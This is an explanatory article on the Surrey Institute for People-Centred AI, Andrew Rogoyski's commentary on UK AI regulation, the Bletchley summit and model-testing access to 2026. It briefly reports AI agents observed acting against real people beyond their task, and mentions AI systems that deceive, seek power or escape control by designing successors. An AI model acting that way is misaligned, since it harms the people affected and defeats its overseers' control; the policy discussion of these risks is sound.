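# The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI on UK AI regulation and the Bletchley AI Safety Summit

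## The institute and who speaks for it

The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI (PAI) is a research institute of the University of Surrey in Guildford, south-west of London. Most of its work is technical research on artificial intelligence (AI), much of it on images, sound and language. Since 2023 its members have also commented publicly on how the UK government should regulate AI. Their comments cover the March 2023 white paper on the government's approach to regulation, the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, and copyright. Most of the comments come from Andrew Rogoyski, the institute's director of innovation and partnerships, who sometimes speaks for himself, so not all of them represent the institute's position.

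### Origin and structure

The university launched the institute in November 2021 at a St James's Palace reception hosted by its chancellor, the Duke of Kent. The government had published a ten-year national AI strategy two months earlier. The University of Surrey's home page for the institute, *Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence (PAI)*, links it to that strategy and lists "UK leadership of an inclusive and responsible AI-driven economy" as one aim. The institute's purpose thus included both economic growth and public benefit from the start.

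The institute grew out of the Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing (CVSSP), a Surrey group that works on machine perception, or software that interprets images, video and sound. According to the University of Surrey's *Impact and news* page, the centre has a history of nearly 40 years. Adrian Hilton, a computer vision professor, is the institute's founding director and has also directed CVSSP. His co-director, Yi-Zhe Song, leads a laboratory that builds image generators, including one with the company Stability AI. The institute's other partners include the BBC, so it has ties both to firms that make generative AI and to organisations that make the material such systems learn from.

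The university wanted to build a body around this core that reached into every faculty. It already had a cross-university network, AI@Surrey, which dates from 2018 and had about 300 researchers in more than 30 groups. According to the University of Surrey's *Vision and challenges*, these groups ranged from mathematics and computer science to law, sociology, veterinary science and hospitality. The institute builds on this network, but the 300 researchers are not its staff. Many of the people who carry the institute's name have their main post in a department and are also "fellows" of the institute. A body organised this way is unlikely to have a single opinion on AI policy, and at least once two of its members read the same document quite differently.

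### What "people-centred" commits the institute to

The institute uses "people-centred AI" to mean research that starts from the problems of individuals and societies and then asks how AI could help with them. The institute sees the usual practice as building the technology first and looking for uses afterwards. In the University of Surrey's *The Future Says make AI part of the answer*, Hilton describes the change as leading AI research "from the human perspective, rather than a purely technological one". The university says this approach is meant to address fears that machines will take people's jobs and that biased systems which exclude parts of society will come to govern people's lives.

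Two projects show this in practice. A breast screening team has developed models that pass a mammogram to a radiologist when the software is uncertain. Another team, with £8.45 million of public research funding over five years, is working with Deaf organisations and researchers to build a system that translates between spoken language and sign language.

None of this amounts to a view on regulation. A person who accepts the idea will presumably want some protection against biased or unaccountable systems, and the institute lists law and regulation among its fields of expertise. But the idea doesn't settle whether that protection should be required by law or only recommended in guidance. Nor does it settle whether one regulator should oversee AI or each industry's regulator should handle it separately, which was a central question about the white paper.

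People at the institute have used the people-centred idea to argue both for and against stricter rules. In an interview on 30 March 2023 with Archives of IT, a charity that records the careers of people in the computing industry, Rogoyski asked for firmer rules than the government had planned, so that AI would work "for the benefit of human beings" and would not become a free-for-all driven by profit (*Andrew Rogoyski*, 2023). Two years later the institute used the phrase "people-centred approach" when it backed the government's proposed copyright exception, which would let developers train AI on creative works unless the creators objected. One of its reasons was that a stricter rule would slow down research. Both arguments can reasonably claim to start from people, so the label alone is a poor guide to what the institute or its members will say about a given law.

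### Andrew Rogoyski

Rogoyski came to the university in 2020 after about 30 years in industry and government. His doctorate, from King's College London, was on using lasers to produce X-rays. He worked at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, a national research centre, and in 1990 joined Logica, a British software company, where he stayed for about eleven years.

He did his first work on AI there, some of it on passive sonar, which detects distant ships and submarines by listening for them. His team built an expert system for the task, a program whose rules come from long interviews with human specialists. In the interview Rogoyski recalled that the program could show its operators, in words, how it had reached each conclusion. It was also expensive to keep up to date, because somebody had to rewrite the rules whenever the specialists learned something new, and he thinks this is why expert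 systems in general died out. He contrasted them with today's large neural networks, whose builders know what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. If such a network refuses a mortgage or crashes a car, he said, it may be impossible to explain the error and hard to hold anyone accountable for it.

He left Logica for Esys, a space consultancy, and then ran the space division of QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was once part of the civil service. He later worked at two more consultancies, Charteris and Defence Strategy and Solutions, advising government clients on technology and, increasingly, cyber security.

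The part of his career most relevant to regulation came next. While at Roke Manor Research, an engineering firm, he spent two years on secondment to the Office of Cyber Security and Information Assurance in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government. He describes his position there as "a proxy for industry". He wrote the first UK strategy for exporting cyber security products and, according to his University of Surrey profile, *Andrew Rogoyski*, contributed to new export controls. Officials who were used to controlling military hardware at a border now had to consider software that a company could send anywhere instantly. Some of it had no military purpose. Tools for profiling social media users, for example, were ordinary commercial products until a government used them against its own citizens. General-purpose AI raises much the same difficulty, and Rogoyski had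 met it inside government a decade before most commentators on AI policy had to consider it. He also thought well of the cyber security programme because it ran across all departments, which may help explain why the white paper's sector-by-sector design troubled him.

After the Cabinet Office, he headed a new cyber security business at CGI, an IT services company, and returned to Roke Manor as innovation director before moving to Surrey, where his job is to build partnerships. He told Surrey Research Park, the university's science park, in *forging links between business and academia*, that he could "speak the languages of both business and science". His profile also mentions advisory roles with techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, and with the bank NatWest. The scientific papers listed there date from 1986 to 2006 and deal mainly with X-ray lasers, sonar and the recognition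 of targets in images; a later report concerns the adoption of AI in Thailand. He comments on AI policy from long experience of technology companies and Whitehall more than from research on regulation.

His title can mislead. At least one item of university news calls him "PAI Director", but the director is Hilton.

### Comments to journalists

Most of Rogoyski's statements on UK policy reached the public through the Science Media Centre, a London charity that acts as a press office for science. It has around 100 funders and caps each one's contribution at 5% of the centre's annual income, except for a few large trusts such as Wellcome.

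When a science story breaks, staff at the Science Media Centre ask experts in its database for comments and email these to news journalists as they arrive, sometimes in several batches over a day. The comments then go into a searchable archive, where they remain available in full whatever newspapers quoted from them. According to the centre's *FAQs from journalists* (2016), experts should work for respected institutions, publish in peer-reviewed journals, have a good record in their field, and be willing and able to deal with the media. The centre does not choose them for their point of view, and it may put forward experts who disagree.

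The Science Media Centre also asks the experts who comment to declare their interests, but this is voluntary and the results are patchy. Its *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* shows that 15 of the 22 people who commented on the Prime Minister's October 2023 speech, including Rogoyski, did not reply to the request.

Speed matters a great deal in this arrangement. In its invitation to new experts, reprinted in the Microbiology Society's *Joining the Science Media Centre expert database* (2018), the centre warns that "most of the time a story will only be big for a day" and asks scientists to give media work priority on that day. At the time it had more than 3,000 people in its database. The Science Media Centre's *for scientists* page offers researchers guides to answering complex questions in a two-minute news interview. The New Zealand Science Media Centre, which is separate, is blunter.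 Its *Writing a good quote* advises scientists to be quick and to assume that a busy journalist may be able to take in one succinct paragraph at most.

Rogoyski's comments are longer than that but show the same pressure. His reaction to the October 2023 speech has ten short paragraphs on almost as many subjects, including education, terrorism, fake images and the scale of American investment. He wanted companies that displace workers to take some responsibility for retraining them, but he did not say whether the law should compel them to or who would pay if they refused. A comment written for that day's news could hardly answer both questions, so the lack of a detailed scheme in these texts is weak evidence that he did not have one. A quick comment can also be informed. When the government replied in February 2024 to the consultation on its white paper, Rogoyski quoted the reply four times,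 according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*.

Two of the institute's members commented on the same statement about AI risk, which makes it easier to judge whether such comments speak for the institute. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023, ranking extinction from AI among the world's most serious risks. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* contains replies from Rogoyski and from Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics at Surrey. Rogoyski thought the threat "could be real" and feared an economic shock most. Mendez Maldonado thought the warning was mainly about people misusing AI that already existed, and repeated other experts' view that a machine takeover was very unlikely with current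 technology. Their positions are compatible but too different to combine into one statement by the institute. The page mentions Mendez Maldonado's fellowship at the institute only in his declaration of interests at the foot.

### Commentaries and formal submissions

The university also publishes signed commentaries by its staff, such as *Why we shouldn't worry about AI taking our jobs (yet)*, from 8 March 2023 (Rogoyski, 2023). It has five references and the label "expert commentary", which marks the opinion as the author's, although the university's press team sent it out as a press release. An author chooses the subject of a piece like this and has more time for it than for a same-day comment, but it is still one person's view at one moment. Rogoyski argued that the new language models would "probably not" displace human work in the short term. Twelve weeks later, in his reply about extinction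 risk, his "abiding concern" was that companies would adopt AI so fast that the loss of jobs and the disruption of whole industries would shock the economy. He may have changed his mind, or he may have raised a different worry because he was answering a different question. Either way, a reader who had taken the March commentary for the institute's position on jobs would have had to revise that reading by the end of May.

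A formal submission is a better basis for saying what the institute itself thinks. The clearest example is its response to the government's consultation on copyright and AI, which uses "we" throughout, makes nine recommendations and answers the government's numbered questions in turn. The questionnaire set out four policy options and asked respondents which they preferred and why, so the institute had to commit to a position in a way that Rogoyski never had to when commenting to journalists. Even this response does not give only the institute's views. The institute wrote it jointly with DECaDE, a Surrey-led research centre on the digital economy whose commercial partners include Adobe and the BBC, and at one point the text gives the opinion of "the University".

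Other submissions carry the names of individuals. The University of Surrey credits the institute with evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but names Sabine Braun, Constantin Orasan and Rogoyski as the contributors. Rogoyski and a colleague at the Surrey Centre for Cyber Security wrote a paper on the cyber security of AI. The university lists both submissions as the institute's policy work, which suggests that the institute was willing to back them. They have more institutional backing than a comment to journalists, but less than a response written in the institute's own name.

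In order of date, the main statements on UK policy and on the risks of advanced AI are these:

- **30 March 2023:** Rogoyski criticises the white paper in his interview with Archives of IT, one day after its publication.
- **30 May 2023:** Rogoyski and Mendez Maldonado comment on the extinction statement.
- **26 October 2023:** Rogoyski comments on the speech in which the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute.
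- **November 2023:** Rogoyski tells the Science Media Centre that the declaration agreed at Bletchley Park is welcome but "falls short".
- **February 2024:** Rogoyski comments on the government's response to the white paper consultation.
- **March 2024:** The university reports the evidence to the House of Lords inquiry into large language models.
- **August 2024:** Rogoyski and his colleague respond to the government's call for views on the cyber security of AI.
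- **Early 2025:** The institute and DECaDE respond to the consultation on copyright and AI.

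## The 2023 white paper and the government's 2024 response

On 29 March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a plan for regulating AI through existing regulators, without a new AI law. The white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), rests on five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, to the degree that each use calls for
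- fairness
- accountability and governance, so that it is clear who answers for a system
- contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge an AI decision and have a wrong one put right

Each regulator was to work out what these principles meant in its own field. For instance, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would decide what fairness requires of a system that processes personal data, and the medicines regulator would decide what safety requires of diagnostic software. DSIT chose this approach because it believed the risk depends on how AI is used. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, compared a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same technology giving medical advice. A rule for chatbots in general would apply equally to both uses, whereas a health regulator could address only the medical advice.

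The five principles had no legal force of their own, so regulators enforcing existing laws did not have to apply the principles as well. DSIT expected to add a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. It would drop the idea if the framework worked well enough without one. The duty would have bound only regulators and would have placed no new legal obligations on the companies that build AI.

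Businesses had told the government that the existing patchwork of rules caused uncertainty, so DSIT also planned some central support. A team inside government, rather than a new AI regulator, would monitor how the framework was working, assess risks across the economy and look for gaps. The team would also support sandboxes (schemes in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision), educate businesses and the public, and keep UK rules compatible with those of other countries.

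This design suits single-purpose products better than general-purpose models. If a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency all use the same model, each answers to its own regulator for how it uses the model, but no regulator is clearly responsible for the model itself. Much of the later debate, including Rogoyski's contribution, concerns this gap.

### The institute's submission and the "laissez faire" remark

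The public consultation on the white paper ran for 12 weeks, until 21 June 2023. The institute took part and is listed as a respondent in the government's response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024). DSIT analysed 209 submissions to its online survey but published only summaries, which do not show where the institute or any other respondent stood. Over half of the respondents thought a statutory duty would clarify and strengthen the regulators' mandates. A majority also thought the principles would cover the risks of AI if regulators implemented them effectively, and those who disagreed tended to doubt that anyone could enforce them.

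On 30 May 2023, while the consultation was still open, Rogoyski told the Science Media Centre in a comment on extinction risk that he was relieved the government had "woken up" to being out of step with international opinion. He said regulation in Europe, the US and China was "way ahead of the UK's laissez faire approach".

Rogoyski was right about China, which already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021 but did not adopt it until 2024. His comparison with the US is the weakest of the three, because the US had no federal AI law, and President Biden's executive order, which made developers of the most powerful models report to the government, came five months after his remark. "Laissez faire" is also too strong for the UK as a whole, since data protection, equality and consumer law all applied to AI. The term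 better fits the white paper's treatment of developers of large models, since the paper placed no new obligations on them.

### What the government changed in February 2024

In its response, DSIT kept the five principles non-statutory, though it promised to keep reviewing whether to introduce a duty. It gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It had also recruited the central team that would assess risks.

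The larger change concerned the most capable general-purpose models, where DSIT now accepted that its approach might miss significant risks and leave developers unaccountable. It expected every country to want binding requirements on these developers eventually, and it sketched what British ones might look like. The government would select a small number of companies based on the computing power used to train their models and on tests of what the models can do. Those companies might then have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in specified ways or meet standards of corporate governance.

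The government was not ready to legislate, however. DSIT argued that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. The government would legislate only if it found that existing safeguards were no longer adequate and that existing legal powers could not fill the gap. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and be confident that a law could reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

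Two of the experts whose comments the Science Media Centre published alongside Rogoyski's were more positive. Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, welcomed the decision to use existing regulators' expertise. Her institute had a stake in the plan, since it was among the bodies whose research DSIT wanted regulators to draw on. The Surrey institute had a smaller stake, as the home of one of the 24 doctoral training centres that DSIT listed among its investments. Andrew Garrett, president of the Royal Statistical Society, liked the request for regulators' plans and thought that "urgency is certainly warranted". He also wanted regulators to be consistent with one another and the government to hear from people outside the big technology companies.

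Rogoyski disagreed with them less than it seems, because his main subject was the developers of large models, whom neither of them discussed at any length. Someone can consistently think that the medicines regulator should oversee medical AI and that nobody is overseeing the company whose model the medical product runs on.

### Rogoyski's objections

Rogoyski began with DSIT's admission that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules" on the developers of the most powerful systems. He took this to show that the UK lacks "sovereign control" over the big AI companies, which are mostly American or Chinese.

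DSIT's explanation was instead that existing rules mostly apply to whoever uses an AI system, even though the user may be unable to find or fix a fault in the underlying model. In its hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier and unfairly rejects a well-qualified candidate because the underlying model, which a foreign company trained on old hiring data, is biased. The law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, sometimes the supplier, and probably not the company that trained the model.

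The same problem would arise if that company were British. Foreign ownership adds a second one, because a UK regulator may have little power over a company with no substantial presence in the country. A new law could solve the first problem fairly easily, but it would do much less about the second unless foreign companies chose to comply. DSIT promised only to consider whether its rules needed to apply abroad. Rogoyski was right that the second problem exists, but the passage he quoted is mainly about the first. He also said that businesses, government bodies and schools were using generative AI with "no UK controls in place". The UK had no controls written for generative AI, but its existing laws still applied.

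He also quoted a line about AI helping firms to "gain or entrench market power" and asked for ways to prevent the harm this could cause. The line summarises a finding of the Competition and Markets Authority. DSIT had followed it with a remedy, a bill to give the authority more power over digital markets, which was then before Parliament and passed in May 2024. Rogoyski did not mention the bill, but he welcomed DSIT's work with the equality and data protection regulators on bias in AI systems.

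Rogoyski's most important objection was to the delay. DSIT had written that AI would require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured", and he replied, "I'm not sure we should wait for AI risks to mature." His reply slightly changes the meaning, because DSIT proposed to wait until it understood the risks, which is easier to defend than waiting for the risks to grow. DSIT had set up the AI Safety Institute partly to gain that understanding.

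The objection still has force, because DSIT gave no date and no measurable test for when it would understand enough. All of its conditions also had to be met, so a minister who wanted to delay legislation could always point to one that the evidence had not yet met. And the AI Safety Institute could examine unreleased models only if the companies agreed. A law requiring companies to give access to their models and report serious incidents would have helped the government learn about the risks, so it made little sense to delay such a law until the government understood them. Rogoyski did not make this argument, though it supports his conclusion.

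The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which studies the effects of data and AI on society, made a more detailed case against waiting. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, credited the government with strengthening its approach and called the new risk team and the AI Safety Institute promising first steps. But he described the overall approach as "all eyes, no hands", meaning that the government could now see risks coming but had given itself little power to stop them. He compared the £10 million for regulators with the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that the UK spends on safety in other critical industries. He also pointed out, as Rogoyski had not, that some areas, such as the workplace and the administration of tax and benefits, have no dedicated regulator to apply the principles, and that the government had proposed nothing to fill the gap.

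Birtwistle said that a bill, once introduced, would probably take a year or more to become law, and that ChatGPT-style systems had gone from a research niche to mass use in about that time. A government that waits until it is sure it needs a law will therefore go without one for at least another year. This is a stronger version of Rogoyski's complaint because it holds even if the government is right to want better evidence first.

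### The spending comparison

Rogoyski also thought the UK was investing far too little. The government had announced £100 million alongside its response. He compared this sum with the funding of Mistral, a French AI company that raised a similar amount within four weeks of its formation. The £100 million was only the new money. DSIT also pointed to more than £1.5 billion that the government had committed to public supercomputers in 2023. Even that was small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Rogoyski noted were going into AI in the American private sector.

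He then went further and wrongly said that any one of the large US AI companies spends more on research and development (R&D) than UK government and industry combined. The Office for National Statistics put all R&D carried out in the UK in 2022 at about £70 billion, or nearly $90 billion. In their accounts for 2023, Alphabet (Google's parent company) reported R&D spending of about $45 billion, Meta about $38 billion and Microsoft about $27 billion. The UK total includes some money from charities, universities and foreign funders, but these sources make up much less than half of it, so government and industry still spent more than Alphabet. Only Amazon came close, with about $86 billion, but its figure covers "technology and infrastructure", a broader category that includes the cost of running its data centres.

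Rogoyski could correctly have made the weaker claim that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more on R&D than the whole of the UK, and that each spent more than the British government, whose R&D budget was about £20 billion a year. He may have been thinking only of AI research, where the gap was much wider, but he did not say so. His conclusion that the UK would have to spend substantially more "just to stay in the game" does not depend on the faulty comparison.

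### The forecast and the law since 2024

Rogoyski predicted that no statutory obligations on AI providers would come before the general election, and that a new government would then need months to decide what to do. "We're looking at a couple of years," he said. By then, he expected, AI would have moved on and the UK would "probably have no choice" but to follow the American and European approach to regulation.

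The first part was a safe prediction, because the King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's bills for the session, had contained no general AI bill. The rest closely matched a forecast that Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had made before that speech. He told PoliticsHome that without a bill in the coming session, the UK could have no AI law until mid to late 2025, and that European or American rules might become the default in the meantime.

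Rogoyski's version nevertheless reached the House of Commons. On 17 April 2024 the Labour MP Nia Griffith cited "Dr Rogoyski of the University of Surrey" on the danger of delay and asked Donelan for a timetable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), a copy of the official record. Donelan replied that Griffith was confusing regulation with legislation. She said the UK already had plenty of regulation and the government would legislate but wanted "to get that legislation right", and she gave no date. Her distinction was a reasonable answer to Griffith's question about regulation, but it did not address Rogoyski's argument, which was specifically about statutory obligations.

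Labour won the election in July 2024, and the King's Speech promised a law. A minister confirmed that the new government had committed itself to placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). More than two years later there was still no such law, so Rogoyski's "couple of years", which had sounded pessimistic in 2024, turned out to be too short. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of any duty to report incidents and of any legal power to obtain access to models or halt their release. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

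Rogoyski and Clark's prediction that the UK would follow the US and Europe has proved less accurate, partly because the US and Europe took different approaches. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In the US, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's law. The UK has no statute for frontier AI, which leaves it closer to the American position, but it got there by delaying its own bill rather than by copying another country. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the EU's law, so the prediction was partly right for them.

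The government's intentions were unclear by the autumn of 2026. In September a spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient, according to *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The same month, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

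By December ministers had put international agreement ahead of a dedicated British law. They hoped to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to settle common standards first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A few days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his reasons, which were that frontier AI development is concentrated in the US and China, and that the country could lose access to the technology if it passed a law of its own. In 2024 Rogoyski had used the same dependence on foreign companies to argue that the UK should hurry.

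## Extreme risk, the Prime Minister's speech and the Bletchley summit

Rogoyski took a public position on the most serious risks of AI before the UK government had a policy on them. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. About 1,000 people had signed it when Archives of IT interviewed Rogoyski that week. He said he had tried to sign too, but the servers had crashed because so many people were doing the same.

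He read the letter as a request to hold back GPT-5, but not other research, while people took "a cold hard look" at what they were about to do. That is a fair summary, since the letter said it was not calling for a general halt to AI development. His reason was that a breakthrough might be getting closer, and that people might then be unable to control a system they had built. He thought the most likely route was for AI systems to design more capable successors, which would design their own, until people could no longer understand how the machines worked. He acknowledged that this was much debated and said only that it deserved very serious attention.

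### The extinction statement

Two months later, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Rogoyski put much less emphasis on loss of control in his comments to the Science Media Centre. He thought the threat could be real but that "the method might not be quite what we expect". He most feared an economic shock like those caused by Covid and the war in Ukraine. He also worried about false information, including a malicious AI that could manipulate what people believe to be true. Neither would require a superintelligent machine, and he thought a malicious AI could wreck a fragile economy far more easily than it could wage a robot war against people.

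Rogoyski didn't explain how these disasters might lead to extinction. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, tried to in the same set of comments. He suggested that fake evidence might tip a conflict into nuclear war, or persuade so many people to ignore climate change that nobody could stop it.

Mendez Maldonado read the statement as a warning about misuse, and gave the examples of using drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons and robot navigation to aim weapons. The statement is 22 words long and contains no such examples. He was probably thinking of a list of risks elsewhere on the Center for AI Safety's website that mentioned chemical weapons. But that list also included AI systems that deceive people or seek power, so misuse was only part of what worried the Center. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that the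 statement gave no indication of how extinction might happen.

Rogoyski also said that it might take an "AI Incident" to bring governments together to discuss the problem. Governments met at Bletchley Park five months later, although no such incident had occurred.

### The October speech and the three tests

On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, Sunak gave a speech on AI and the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate" a technology that nobody yet fully understood, and he announced the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models and publish its findings.

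Rogoyski told the Science Media Centre that the paper was a good summary, though he wanted the government to stop mixing its messages about existential threat with those about economic opportunity. He said that large language models had brought truly intelligent machines a step closer, and that powerful systems would have to be aligned with human interests, but "nobody knows how to do that yet". Alignment here means getting a system to pursue what people actually want, including in situations its developers did not foresee. Stuart Armstrong, whose company Aligned AI works on the problem, told the centre that his team had made substantial progress. The two views are compatible, because developers in 2023 could already train a chatbot to follow most instructions, but nobody had shown that such methods would work on a system more capable than the people supervising it.

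A few paragraphs later Rogoyski wrote of misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states that "the problem isn't AI, it's bad people". This doesn't fit well with his point about alignment, because a badly aligned system could do harm even if everyone using it meant well. The two problems also need different remedies, since limiting who can use a model helps against terrorists but doesn't stop the model from pursuing the wrong goal for a legitimate user.

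He welcomed the AI Safety Institute and proposed three tests of whether it was viable:

- whether it would get access to AI systems developed in the US, China and other countries
- whether it could evaluate them quickly
- whether it could influence how companies deploy them around the world

He did not say how fast would be fast enough or how much influence would count. But the tests were more useful than most of that day's commentary because later events could show whether the AI Safety Institute had passed them. They were also demanding, and he must have known this, because he ended the same comment by saying that the UK had "very limited sovereign control" over frontier AI.

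### What the Bletchley Declaration committed states to

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. Its main product was a short text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, supported it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

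The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or lose control of them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The text does not mention extinction. It covers bias, privacy and fairness more briefly, but calls them "critically important" too.

The signatories made modest commitments. They resolved to keep cooperating on these risks and to support an international network of safety research, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Each country would develop its own policies, which could vary with its circumstances and laws. The signatories said developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The Declaration doesn't limit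 what anyone may build or provide for inspections or penalties. A government could keep to it without passing any law on frontier AI, and the UK still has not passed one.

In a separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. A week later, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, described this to MPs as a landmark agreement and said the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before releasing them, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The published statement is vaguer, and no company promises in it to hand over a particular model or to delay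 a release if the results are bad.

China took no part in the testing statement. Clifford denied any disagreement and said the reason was jurisdiction, because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western companies had none there.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Rogoyski welcomed the Declaration but said "it falls short of binding arrangements" that would control the kind of AI under development. He thought the AI Safety Institute and its planned American counterpart were sensible, but feared that AI would have moved on by the time they were set up and understood how to operate. He wanted technical and legal controls, preferably agreed internationally.

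Rogoyski was right that the Declaration was not binding, but it is less clear that the organisers could have got more. Clifford told the MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda, and that they had to keep the text fairly general because the countries signing it differed. A binding agreement would almost certainly have had fewer signatories, and Rogoyski did not say whether he would have accepted one without China or the US.

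### Where other experts disagreed

Some experts who commented on the same events thought the government was taking extreme risk too seriously. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath welcomed Sunak's promise not to rush, and said it would be premature to make rules on the basis of "perceived existential threats". Researchers had reported that language models seemed to acquire new skills unpredictably as they grew, which raised the possibility of unintended, dangerous skills, but his team attributed most of these apparent skills to the models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the user's prompt. If that was right, users were in control, and companies could release the models without worrying about hidden hazards.

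Later developments have weakened this argument. Even if size alone did not make models reason better, developers improved them in other ways, and hazards appeared that users had not requested. In 2026, government testers observed AI agents acting against real people in ways that went beyond their task.

A larger group wanted attention on the harm AI was already doing. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at Sheffield, had said in May that there was no evidence of an existential threat, and that looking for one distracted from inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, courts and recruitment. He still said the country desperately needed regulation. Mike Cook of King's College London made a similar complaint about Sunak's references to chemical weapons and extinction. Elena Simperl, also at King's, objected that the Declaration focused on frontier models and neglected the powerful systems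 of the previous ten years.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised the government's reasons for waiting to regulate. He argued that legislators do not need to understand a technology fully before they regulate it, because they can start from the values they want to protect. The EU included rules on automated decisions in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, long before modern AI. His argument applies more easily to fairness and privacy than to loss of control, where everyone already agrees on the value at stake and the difficulty is knowing how to protect it.

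Like Rogoyski, several commentators took the extreme risks seriously and thought the response too weak. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which was "very likely to be insufficient". He noted that President Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, went further by using existing legal powers to impose binding requirements. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds did not think existential risks were imminent, but wanted negotiations to start at once because a global agreement would take a long time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge praised the degree of consensus, but noted that the safety policies six leading companies had just published still lacked key details. He also warned that the science of evaluating general-purpose systems was immature, which was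 a problem for a summit that relied so heavily on testing.

Much of the disagreement between these groups depends on whether work on extreme risk takes attention away from present harm. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham did not think it had to. She said the UK was already behind on concrete harms and should not fall behind on existential ones too, and she proposed requiring external evaluation before new models are approved. Evaluators could check a model for bias as well as for whether it helps people make biological weapons. Events since then give the distraction argument only limited support, because Parliament has passed no law on extreme risk that could have crowded out laws on everyday harm.

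Shortly before the summit, the UK government promised in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the AI Safety Institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and disinformation" to cyber and biological threats. But Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh predicted that it would focus narrowly on national security, probably in close collaboration with the dominant companies. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias. Rovatsos was largely right, although the institute has continued to study some wider questions, including how chatbots persuade people.

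### Access to models

For most of its existence, the AI Security Institute has had fairly good access to American models. By the end of 2024, it had worked with its US counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But companies gave this access voluntarily, and in September 2026 they stopped giving it for some models. Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with the institute, leaving the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

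Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK until American officials had tested them. An official explained that "they're American companies". The request affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October the White House reversed its position, a change that The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) attributed to a report in the Telegraph. The companies can therefore share their models again, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to compel them to.

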